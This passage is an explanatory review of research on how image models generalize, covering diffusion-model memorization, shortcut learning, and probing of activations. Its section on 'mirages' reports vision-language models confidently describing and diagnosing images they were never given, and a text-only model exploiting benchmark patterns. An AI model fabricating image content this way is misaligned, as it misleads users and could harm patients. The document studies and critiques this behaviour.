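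The contrast between rules and stored examples is also less sharp than it sounds. If K multiplies two lists of features entry by entry and adds up the products, the method can combine the training examples in advance into a single list of weights, and then it no longer needs the images. The same calculation can then be described either as a comparison with stored examples or as a rule.

Accuracy on new images therefore doesn't show whether a classifier has learned a rule or stored its examples. Shortcuts add further doubt because they also work on test images from the same collection. Image generators allow a clearer test because they produce whole pictures, which researchers can compare with every picture in the training set.

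### Two generators with no training images in common

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues trained pairs of diffusion models on photographs of celebrities' faces shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels. The two models in a pair had the same design but no training images in common, and the researchers had removed near-duplicates from the collection. Each model's training set contained between one and 100,000 faces. The researchers then gave both models in a pair the same random noise as a starting point and compared the faces they produced.

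With up to 100 training images, each model reproduced a face from its own set, so the two outputs showed different people. With 1,000, the outputs resembled training faces but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly the same face, and it did not resemble the closest face in either training set.

At that size, the models also removed noise from new faces as well as they did from their training faces. But two models can have the same average error while disagreeing about individual pictures, so the agreement between their outputs is stronger evidence. If each model had built its face from stored faces, the results should have differed, because the models would have stored different people. They shared their design, their training procedure and whatever is true of celebrity photographs in general. The network also could not have stored 100,000 such images in detail,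 because they contain 640 million pixels and it has only 7.6 million parameters.

The two models did not always agree. Starting from one noise image, they followed the same path for about half of the process and then produced different faces. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found similar agreement when they trained each model on 20,000 small pictures of bedrooms. When they used only 100 pictures, the outputs combined patches from several training pictures, so an output that matches no single training picture may still consist of copied parts.

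Part of what the models have in common comes from the network's design. The researchers shuffled the pixels of every face in the same random way and trained a network on the results. It did much worse than on ordinary faces, though a perfect denoiser would have done equally well by undoing the shuffle. The network's success with ordinary faces depends on a built-in tendency to treat neighbouring pixels as related, which suits photographs.

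Agreement also doesn't show how much the models have learned. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment with two separate sets of 30,000 faces, in which the outputs agreed even between models of different designs. The researchers compared these models with a much simpler denoiser that uses only the average picture and how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. The simple denoiser reproduced much of the agreement, and was more consistent across the two sets than the deep networks. When the two sets had different statistics, the networks agreed much less. Agreement is therefore good evidence that a model has learned something general about its training data, but two models can agree because both have learned very little.

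### New pictures from old patches

In theory, a diffusion model that trained perfectly could only copy. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why. Suppose the model has a noisy picture x and has to estimate the clean one. Leaving out a rescaling, the estimate with the lowest possible training loss is a weighted average of the training images aᵢ:

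D(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ aᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − aⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the noise level, and wᵢ is the probability that x is a noisy version of image aᵢ. At first, many images have some weight, but as the noise falls, small differences in distance matter more. If there are two training images with weights of 88% and 12%, halving σ changes them to 99.97% and 0.03%, even if x stays the same. The model also moves x towards the more likely image, which increases that image's weight further. The process ends at a single training image, so a model that produces anything new must not have fully met its training objective.

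Kamb and Ganguli attribute this shortfall to two limits of convolutional networks. At each step, the network adjusts a pixel using only a square of nearby pixels, and it treats every position in the picture alike. They derived a formula for the best estimate under these limits. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding square with every square of the same size anywhere in the training images, then moves the pixel towards the central pixels of the best matches. Distant parts of the picture can therefore move towards different training images, producing a mosaic.

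Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. With squares of 3 by 3 pixels, the formula can produce any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the square around it. A vast number of patterns satisfy this, including pictures with broad black and white areas, although neither training image contains a boundary between black and white.

The researchers compared the formula with trained networks by starting both from the same noise. They measured the match with r², the squared correlation between the pixels of the two pictures, which is 1 for a perfect match. The table gives the median r² over 100 pictures, along with the result for the formula that only copies.

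| Training pictures | Network | Patch formula | Copying formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Clothing | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Clothing | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Handwritten digits | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Handwritten digits | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Faces | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Faces | U-Net | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

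Elsewhere in the paper, Kamb and Ganguli give 0.90 for two of the ResNet results, which is still far above the copying formula's result. The formula that uses squares needs no training, although the researchers used the trained networks to choose their size at each step. The best size shrank from much of the picture at the start to 3 by 3 pixels at the end. One number per step cannot describe the content of a picture, so the choice of size does little to explain the match.

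The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula often made the same mistake when it started from the same noise. Late in the process, the squares are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere.

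The formula works less well where position matters. For faces, the U-Net's output was closer to a version that takes squares only from the same position in the training images (0.90, compared with 0.85 for the original). Eyes and mouths are in similar places in all these photographs, and the U-Net can use the whole picture to determine a pixel's position.

The match is weakest for the network with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. This matters because most large generators use attention. In the most common type of result, the network drew a recognisable object where the formula gave a less coherent mosaic with similar colours and layout. The r² can be 0.77 despite this difference, because matching large areas of colour raises it and a recognisable animal counts for nothing extra. All the test pictures were only about 32 by 32 pixels.

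The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) lists a competing explanation by Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, in which the reliance on nearby pixels comes from the statistics of the training images. If that is right, networks that are not convolutional could also rely on nearby pixels.

The patch theory weakens the argument from agreement. Two sets of 100,000 faces with no photograph in common probably still contain almost the same small squares of cheek, hair and background, so two models that assembled faces from patches could also agree. However, the formula involves searching every patch in the training set, and a trained network has no such list. The formula predicts what the network will draw but does not show how the network calculates it. A compact set of weights that gives the same results as billions of comparisons is a kind of rule about how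 small areas of a picture continue.

### Why new pictures come before copies

Even a network that can copy its training set may produce new pictures first, so the limits of convolution are not the only thing that prevents copying. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces and tested them repeatedly during training. They counted an output as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest.

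With four million parameters, the networks produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many images they had trained on. They began copying training images later, after about 300 steps per training image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and three million for 10,000. A developer who stops training between these points gets a network that produces new faces but would have started copying if training had continued. In grokking, the order is reversed, and networks memorise before they generalise.

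Larger sets delayed copying in proportion to their size even when the researchers used all the images at every step, so that networks with large and small sets had seen each image equally often. So less frequent exposure to each image can't fully explain the delay.

Their explanation is that neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and a smooth version of the copying formula is close to what would be correct for faces in general. When there is little noise left, the exact formula changes very sharply between one training image and the next. Fitting this detail takes much longer, and more images add more of it. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the same two stages mathematically for a simplified network. Beyond a certain number of images, the network is too small to fit the detail at all and doesn't copy however long it trains.

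Their networks had at most 16 million parameters, and most of the experiments used a simpler training method than the usual one. When they used the usual method on artificial data, both stages still appeared, but after far fewer steps. The number 300 is therefore specific to this experiment and can't be used to predict when a commercial generator will start copying.

### Copies from large generators

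Stable Diffusion, the open image generator, can reproduce training pictures almost exactly, although it trained on so many images that copying might seem unlikely. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that some developers had reported no problem with overfitting, and that some researchers had suggested using generated pictures to protect the privacy of real ones. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises how researchers found copies of training images. They took captions of images that occurred many times in the training data, generated many pictures from each caption, and looked for near-duplicates. With models trained on CIFAR-10, they recovered 1,280 training images, or 2.6% of the collection.

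Duplicates in the training data only partly explain the copying. According to the same summary, the text prompt matters about as much, and copying is much rarer in models that work without prompts. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) links the copying to the CLIP vectors that Stable Diffusion uses to process a prompt. A likely reason is that an unusual caption may match only one training image. For that prompt, the model is much like Kadkhodaie and colleagues' network trained on a single face, even if it was trained on many other images. The same model could then copy a training image for one prompt and produce a new image for another.

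These searches need access to the training images, so outsiders cannot repeat them on generators whose training data is secret, or confirm that an output from such a generator is new.

### What a new picture is evidence of

If a picture is unlike every training image, the model has not copied a whole image, but it may have assembled the picture from familiar patches, as the three-legged trousers show. Each part looks right, which suggests that the network has learned how cloth and edges continue over a few pixels. The number of legs is wrong, so there is no sign that it has learned a rule about trousers. A new picture is evidence of a rule only for the features it gets right, and only if copied patches could not have produced them.

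The small blue triangle from the experiments by Okawa and colleagues is better evidence because no training picture had that combination of labels. When Kamb and Ganguli's formula is applied to a network that uses labels, it takes patches only from training pictures with the requested labels, and here there would be none. Okawa's model still drew the triangle correctly late in training, and the simplest explanation is that it had learned to change colour, shape and size separately. That is a modest rule about three properties in very simple pictures, but stored examples alone would not have been enough to draw the triangle.

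## How does a model get right answers for the wrong reasons?

A network can learn a rule that works on new images but isn't the one its developers wanted. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut. Some rules that fit the training images fail on new images from the same source, which is overfitting. Shortcuts and the intended rule both do well on a standard test, which uses such images, but only the intended rule also passes an out-of-distribution test, whose images differ from the training images in some chosen respect.

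In one demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, because the moons were smaller. The term "shortcut" describes a mismatch between a network's rule and what people intended. This network could not detect the mismatch because nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the right clue.

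### Cows, camels and the ground they stand on

An invented example shows why training can lead a model to use a shortcut. Suppose a collection contains 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels, and 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground, grass for cows and sand for camels. A rule that uses only the ground gets 950 of the 1,000 pictures right. A rule that uses the animal's shape but is wrong 8% of the time gets 920 right.

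The loss favours the ground too. If each rule gives its answer a probability equal to its own accuracy a, the average loss is

−a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a)

which is 0.20 for the ground and 0.28 for shape. Training that has to settle on one of the two rules will therefore settle on the ground. Now swap the backgrounds, so that every animal on grass stands on sand and the reverse. The ground rule scores 5% and the shape rule still scores 92%. A standard test set would not have revealed this, because developers usually make one by setting aside a random part of the same collection, where 95% of the animals are again on their usual ground.

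Some networks identify an animal by its usual background. Geirhos and colleagues cite one that failed to recognise cows on a beach, and note that a network may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Collecting more photographs doesn't necessarily help, because cows do spend most of their time on grass. The usual classification loss also does little to make a network learn a second clue once a simple one predicts the label well.

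Animals can fool researchers in the same way. In one experiment, rats found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, but they seemed to be telling apart subtle colours, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. Geirhos and colleagues recommend ruling out a shortcut before crediting a network with a more impressive ability. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the more impressive claim, but it doesn't mean a shortcut is always the more likely explanation.

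### The photographer's tag

Researchers often call the use of an unintended clue the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse that became famous around 1900 for apparently being able to count and understand questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was responding to slight changes in the questioner's face and could no longer answer when he couldn't see it.

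The best-known case in computer vision also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network previously trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that summarises small local patterns in eight areas of the picture and adds up weighted evidence from them. The two performed almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks true examples above others, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older program.

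To find out what each classifier relied on, the researchers divided its output f(x) among the pixels of the picture, so that the shares Rₚ add up to the whole:

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

The method works backwards through the classifier one layer at a time and produces a heat map of the image areas that contributed most to its output. The deep network relied mostly on the horse and its rider, while in some pictures the older program relied most on a corner containing a small copyright tag.

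About a fifth of the collection's horse pictures had such a tag. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. Nobody had noticed this for almost a decade. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse picture, the older program no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the program classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output. These edits are better evidence than the heat maps because they show what the classifier does when the clue is absent or misplaced.

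A rule that used only the tag would miss four fifths of the horses, so the tag can't explain the whole score, though the story is often told as if it did. When the researchers sorted the program's heat maps, they found four groups. In two of them, the program relied on the tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide ones. In the third it relied on hurdles and other features of riding events, and in the fourth on the horse and rider. One classifier can thus use the intended clue for some pictures and a shortcut for others, and its average score doesn't show that it does both.

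Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference between the classifiers partly to their training data. PASCAL VOC is small and not very varied, while the deep network had already learned from ImageNet, which includes zebras and a type of brown horse. The older program also stored separate measurements for each area of the picture, so it could easily use a tag that always appears near the bottom.

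Deep networks can also get right answers for the wrong reasons, however. The same network classified aeroplanes partly by the strips added at the edges of pictures to make them square, because those strips were usually plain blue sky. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), a different deep network trained on the horse pictures did rely on the tag in the example shown. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) found that a model that learned to treat horses as unusual objects also relied on the tag and responded strongly to bars, grids and fences.

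### Beer drinking in knee X-rays

Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that staff place beside the patient, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which describes software for detecting such problems, lists further cases, including networks that used a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. A drain is a treatment for that condition, so a network that looks for drains will mainly find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

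To test how far this could go, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict things that a knee X-ray should not reveal. They used over 25,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health's Osteoarthritis Initiative, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for whether patients abstained from beer and 0.63 for whether they avoided refried beans, where guessing would give 0.5. Dartmouth Health, where the researchers work, describes such results as highly accurate, which overstates an AUC of 0.63. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a paper about misleading language in AI, uses a better description, "moderate accuracy".

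The researchers do not think the networks succeeded by luck, but they write that the models are "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer". InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t* names differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers as clues the networks could use. Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying the algorithm could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

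A modest difference between clinics is enough to produce such a result. Suppose two clinics each supply half the X-rays, and 70% of patients at the first drink beer, compared with 40% at the second. A network that only identifies the clinic, and gives everyone from the first a higher score, has an AUC of about 0.65. That is slightly better than the real result for beans, although this network has no information about any individual's habits.

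Beer drinking may also be related to age, sex or weight, and a knee X-ray could contain some information about these. The model would then be using information about the patient's body rather than the equipment, but still not a sign of beer in the knee. The published AUCs alone don't show how much each explanation contributes.

Removing the known clues helped only slightly, because the networks then relied on other patterns. This seriously limits the usual remedy of finding the shortcut and correcting for it. Lapuschkin and colleagues could erase the horse tag because it was visible and in one place. But the effect of a particular X-ray machine may be spread over the whole image, in which case a heat map over the knee would look medically reasonable even if the network was relying on that effect.

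Covering part of an image is another way to look for shortcuts. If a network still detects a disease when the relevant part of the body is hidden, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* reports that such tests found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but no sign of them in the performance of networks that detect glaucoma, an eye disease. The paper does not conclude that the glaucoma networks were sound, since a network may look at the right region but use the wrong feature of it, and neither a mask nor a heat map can rule that out.

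### Texture or shape?

Texture is a harder case than a copyright tag, because an animal's fur or skin is part of the animal. In 2019, Geirhos and another group of colleagues tested how much networks depend on texture, using cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People see a cat with an elephant's skin as a cat, but standard networks classified it as an elephant. The researchers concluded that the networks relied strongly on texture and largely made little use of overall shape.

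Burgert and colleagues (2025) suppressed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They reached a different result and dispute that such networks are biased towards texture.

The example of the cows and camels shows how both tests could be right about the same network. Besides the two simple rules, a network could learn a third that weighs both clues by their reliability. The odds that the ground indicates the correct animal are 19 to 1, and the odds for shape are 11.5 to 1. If mistakes about shape are equally common on both kinds of ground, the third rule gives a probability of 99.5% to the animal that both clues indicate. When the clues disagree, it gives a probability of 62% to the animal that the ground indicates.

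| Rule | Ordinary pictures (%) | Backgrounds swapped (%) | Background blanked out (%) | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground only | 95 | 5 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Shape only | 92 | 92 | 92 | 0.28 |
| Both, weighed by reliability | 95 | 5 | 92 | 0.11 |

Swapping the backgrounds is a cue-conflict test. It measures which cue outweighs the other, and the combined rule scores 5% on it, exactly as if it had no information about shape. Blanking out the background is a suppression test. It measures how well the network manages without one of the cues, and here the combined rule does as well as the rule based on shape alone. A slight difference in weight is enough to decide nearly every conflict, so a cue-conflict test can make a network that slightly prefers one cue look as if it depends on that cue entirely.

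The combined rule also has the lowest loss, so training should favour it if the network can learn both clues. A network that fails the swapped test may therefore still have learned something about shape. The failure shows only that the network will give wrong answers when the usual correlation is reversed, which may be all a developer needs to know.

This probably explains only part of the dispute, because texture and shape are harder to separate than an animal and its background. Blurring a photograph removes fine texture but also softens outlines. Cutting it into tiles and shuffling them destroys the overall shape, but a tile may still contain the complete outline of an ear. Researchers who count that outline as shape will find less reliance on texture than those who count it as a local pattern. Geirhos and colleagues group "object textures and other local structures" together, so their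 claim is mainly that networks neglect the object as a whole. A network may also do badly on blurred or shuffled pictures simply because it has never trained on them, whether they lack texture or shape.

Geirhos and colleagues report that networks relied less on texture when trained on images that made texture less useful. They also point out that local features alone are enough to classify many ImageNet photographs correctly, so the original training did little to make networks learn more about overall shape.

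### Answers about missing images

A model that takes both pictures and text has another shortcut, because the wording of a question may give away the answer. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mirage* by asking leading models questions about images without providing the images.

The researchers wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, licence plates and floor plans, and asked them without providing the images. GPT-5 checked whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. If it did neither, the researchers counted it as a mirage. The tested models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages over 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide they hadn't been shown, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle,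 both with convincing details.

The rate depended on the set-up. It rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the prompt told them to base answers on the visual evidence, an instruction common in tests of these models. The researchers used the companies' interfaces for software developers. They found that the ordinary chat products detected a missing image more often, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment.

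Models that describe images they were never given could do harm in medicine. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, again without attaching one. Diagnoses of illness, including heart attacks and melanoma, outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined. The researchers told the model that an image was attached, so the test resembles a failed upload more than a user forgetting to add a file.

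A model that invents an image when there is none may still use an image when there is one. To find out how much pictures contribute to benchmark results, the researchers ran four models on six benchmarks with and without them, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

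Guessing can account for part of these percentages, so they do not mean that the models ignored 70% to 80% of the images. Random guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right. If a model scores 80% with images and guesses without them, its mirage score is 63%, even though everything it achieves beyond guessing comes from the images. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, consists of 430 yes/no questions in the version used here.

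Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies makes the comparison fairer. The next table shows the results for MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images with five possible answers per question, using counts that Asadi and colleagues report for three of the models.

| Model | With images (%) | Without images (%) | Mirage score (%) | After subtracting chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 | 57 |
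| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 | 25 |

Without images, two of the models kept over half of their advantage over guessing, which is a lot for questions that are supposed to require a microscope image. Gemini 3 Pro depended on the images much more. Adding them raised its accuracy by almost 37 points, which conflicts with the paper's claim that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them. The counts may come from a separate run.

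### Guessing, and a model trained without pictures

Benchmark designers already knew that some questions can be answered from their text alone. A common way to find them is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image without telling the model, testing GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. Its accuracy was lower in most categories when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five, and the same in two.

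The researchers suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but otherwise continues as if there were an image and also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. They acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism. The instruction to guess could also have lowered accuracy because it conflicted with the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to answer from the image. Either way, asking a model to guess misses some of the questions it can answer without the image, so benchmarks screened this way depend less on images than their designers believed.

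Some of the hidden patterns probably come from the benchmarks themselves. When Gemini 3 Pro was given questions without their images, it did better if the prompt named the benchmark. This suggests that it had learned what that benchmark's questions are usually like, or that its training data included some of them.

Asadi and colleagues then showed how much a model can gain from such patterns. They took a small, 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays. On test questions it had not trained on, it outperformed all the leading models they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original language model was about nine months older than the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have encountered the test beforehand.

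The small model had 100,000 examples of how the benchmark's questions and wrong answers are worded, while the radiologists had to rely on the X-rays. The model could not examine a patient's scan, so the comparison is less alarming than it sounds. But the benchmark cannot be used to show that another program reads X-rays well, because a program without access to any images beat doctors on it.

### What remains when the easy questions are gone

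Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. With three models, this removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. Much of that would happen even if no model could infer anything from the text, because if three models guess independently among four options, at least one of them is right on about 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58).

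The remaining questions give the best evidence in the study that the models do use images. On MMMU-Pro, 428 questions were left, and none of the three models had answered any of them correctly without the image. With the image, the models answered 67% to 73% of them correctly, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have got most of those answers from the images.

The models did much worse on MicroVQA, where their accuracy on the remaining questions was between 15% and 23%, about what guessing would achieve. The images may still have been useful to the models, because the cleaning also removes questions that a model could have answered with or without the image, and the ones left over are likely to be unusually hard. But the result means that a model's score on one visual benchmark is a poor guide to how well it uses images of another kind. The researchers say they do not claim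 that models never use images, and they present the cleaned scores only to compare the models involved in the cleaning.

Two further studies in 2026 looked for the cause of mirages. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations can be used to predict that it will answer without relying on an image it has been given. They counted a response as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of two open models, using reworded versions of the same question so that the classifier could not infer the label from the topic. The classifier was right 72% to 75% of the time on VQA-RAD, where chance is 50%, and somewhat less often on two other benchmarks.

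A second classifier used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 96% to 97% on VQA-RAD. That score is less impressive than it looks because the labels already depend on how similar the two responses are, and similar responses would tend to produce similar activations.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone, and in the other it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. They base this on differences between the benchmarks. For one of the models, the text of MMMU-Pro questions made the right answer more probable than an empty prompt did, while the text of VQA-RAD questions made it less probable. Yet mirages were common on VQA-RAD, so text clues do not seem to account for all of them. The researchers call this a hypothesis because they did not change the activations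 to see whether the answers changed.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the training objective. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a loss higher than the best model overall by exactly

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is the uncertainty about the answer given whatever follows the bar. If the question already makes the answer fairly predictable, this difference is small, and training has little reason to prefer a model that uses the image. The training data also contain no examples of missing or mismatched images, so the loss places no constraint on how the model responds to them.

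The size of that difference depends on the subject. Ahmed and colleagues tested ten kinds of material, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames, and found that adding the images raised accuracy by anywhere from 1 to 77 percentage points. A general statement that these models do or do not use images would be wrong for at least some subjects.

To fix this, they added the missing cases to the training data. They showed the models each question with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and trained them to decline in the last three cases. Across 15 versions of ten models, the share of mirages on unsuitable images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Training models to refuse in general did not have this effect, so the mismatched images seem to have made the difference. To reject another patient's chest X-ray while accepting the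 right one, a model has to compare the picture's content with the question, which the original training objective hardly rewarded. The models also became too cautious. Across four training runs, one model wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions that came with the correct image.

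## What does it prove that a property can be read from a network's activations?

Ben-Levi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict mirages from a model's activations, and Banerjee and colleagues used one to extract patients' race from a network trained to detect disease. Both classifiers, which are called probes, worked, but it was hard to say what that proved.

### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers freeze a trained network, run labelled images through it and record the activations h of one layer. They then train a small classifier to predict the label from h, and test it on images that it did not train on. The simplest version is the linear probe:

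p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability. Training the probe changes only these weights and b.

A network calculates every activation from the pixels, so no layer can contain information about an image that the pixels lack. Layers differ in how easily that information can be extracted. A large network can learn to find cats from raw pixels, but this doesn't show that the pixels already represented cats. Similarly, a powerful probe may do most of the computation needed to find a property itself. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so if it succeeds, the frozen network has already put the property into a form that is easy to read. The network's own later layers could then read it just as easily. However, a simple probe can miss information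 stored in a more complicated form.

### Do two patches belong to the same object?

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, used probes to test whether vision transformers encode which patches belong together. They took photographs from ADE20K, a collection with hand-drawn object outlines, and divided each into 1,369 patches. For a pair of patches with activations x and y, the probe had to predict whether both were on the same object. Their linear probe was

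σ(w·x + w·y + b)

This probe would do badly on any network, so its poor performance is not evidence about this one. It gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are patches of a mug, and b₁ and b₂ are patches of a plate. The scores for the same-object pairs, a₁a₂ and b₁b₂, have the same total as the scores for the mixed pairs, a₁b₁ and a₂b₂, so the probe can't put both same-object pairs above a cut-off and both mixed pairs below it.

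The quadratic probe compares the patches directly:

σ(xᵀWy + b)

A quadratic probe takes the activations of two patches, x and y, multiplies every number in x by every number in y, weights the products by the table W and adds them up. This form suits vision transformers because attention uses it too. An attention head computes a query Qx and a key Ky, and their dot product is xᵀ(QᵀK)y. If a quadratic probe can detect that two patches belong together, an attention head in the next block could in principle compute the same score in one step and pass information between them.

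Most pairs of patches are on different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The last column of the table shows how much of the remaining 27.4 points a probe on each network's best layer gains.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gap to 100% closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always "different" | 72.6 | 0 |
| Masked autoencoder (MAE) | 76.3 | 14 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 38 |
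| Trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2 | 42 |
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 51 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 64 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 59 |

An even simpler rule, under which two patches are classed as the same object if the distance between them is below a cut-off, reached 77.2%, slightly more than the probe on MAE. Li and colleagues say this rule captures statistics of the dataset, but they don't make clear whether they measured distance in the picture or between activations. If it was in the picture, the MAE probe did no better than a rule that doesn't use the picture's content.

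### Objects, or kinds of object?

A network could classify many pairs of patches correctly by recognising only categories. If one patch looks like part of a dog and the other like part of a chair, they are on different objects. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a probe to give each patch a probability for every category, and scored each pair by Σ p(c)q(c), the probability that both patches belong to the same category. The quadratic probe did better than this category probe from the middle layers of DINOv2-Large onwards. They concluded that the network also encodes which individual object a patch belongs to. The comparison is a little unfair, because they trained the quadratic probe on pairs and the category probe only on naming categories.

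A more direct test used a picture containing two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers it increasingly separated the individual objects, and in the later layers it treated all the red cars as one object. A transformer can tell identical patches apart only by their position, and Li and colleagues found that position also became harder to decode in the late layers. This fits their suggestion that the network uses position to separate objects and later discards it, although the test used only one artificial picture.

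Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, argues that the headline accuracy conceals a more limited ability. Two random patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal compared objects of similar size and found that the probability the probe gave to same-object pairs fell with the distance d between the patches, roughly as

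P(same) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

In DINOv3, it was 0.74 for patches less than three apart and about 0.55 for those 15 to 22 apart. The probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% on those covering 64 or more. It was also 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to confuse two objects of the same category than two of different categories. A plain measure of how similar the activations are showed a gap of only 5 to 6 points.

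Singal accepts that some decline with distance is expected, since neighbouring patches tend to have similar activations. The confusion within categories is more informative, because it remained when Singal compared pairs at equal distances. This is the work of one independent researcher and covers few layers, but it suggests that the probe detects whether patches are close together or show the same kind of object, more than whether they belong to one object.

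### Shuffling what the probe reads

Li and colleagues also changed the activations at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They used W to calculate the part of each patch's activations that the probe relies on, then shuffled these parts among the patches of the same picture. When they trained a simple segmentation layer on the changed activations, its overlap with the correct categories fell from 44.1% to 39.2%, and with individual objects from 35.1% to 28.2%. The DINO part of the training loss rose by 9%, from 0.618 to 0.675.

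In the reverse experiment, they used the hand-drawn outlines to give every patch the average value for its object. Overlap with individual objects rose to 37.0%. Overlap with categories rose slightly when they mixed the average with the original values, but fell to 43.6% when they replaced the original values completely. Some improvement is unsurprising because the outlines already show which patches belong to each object.

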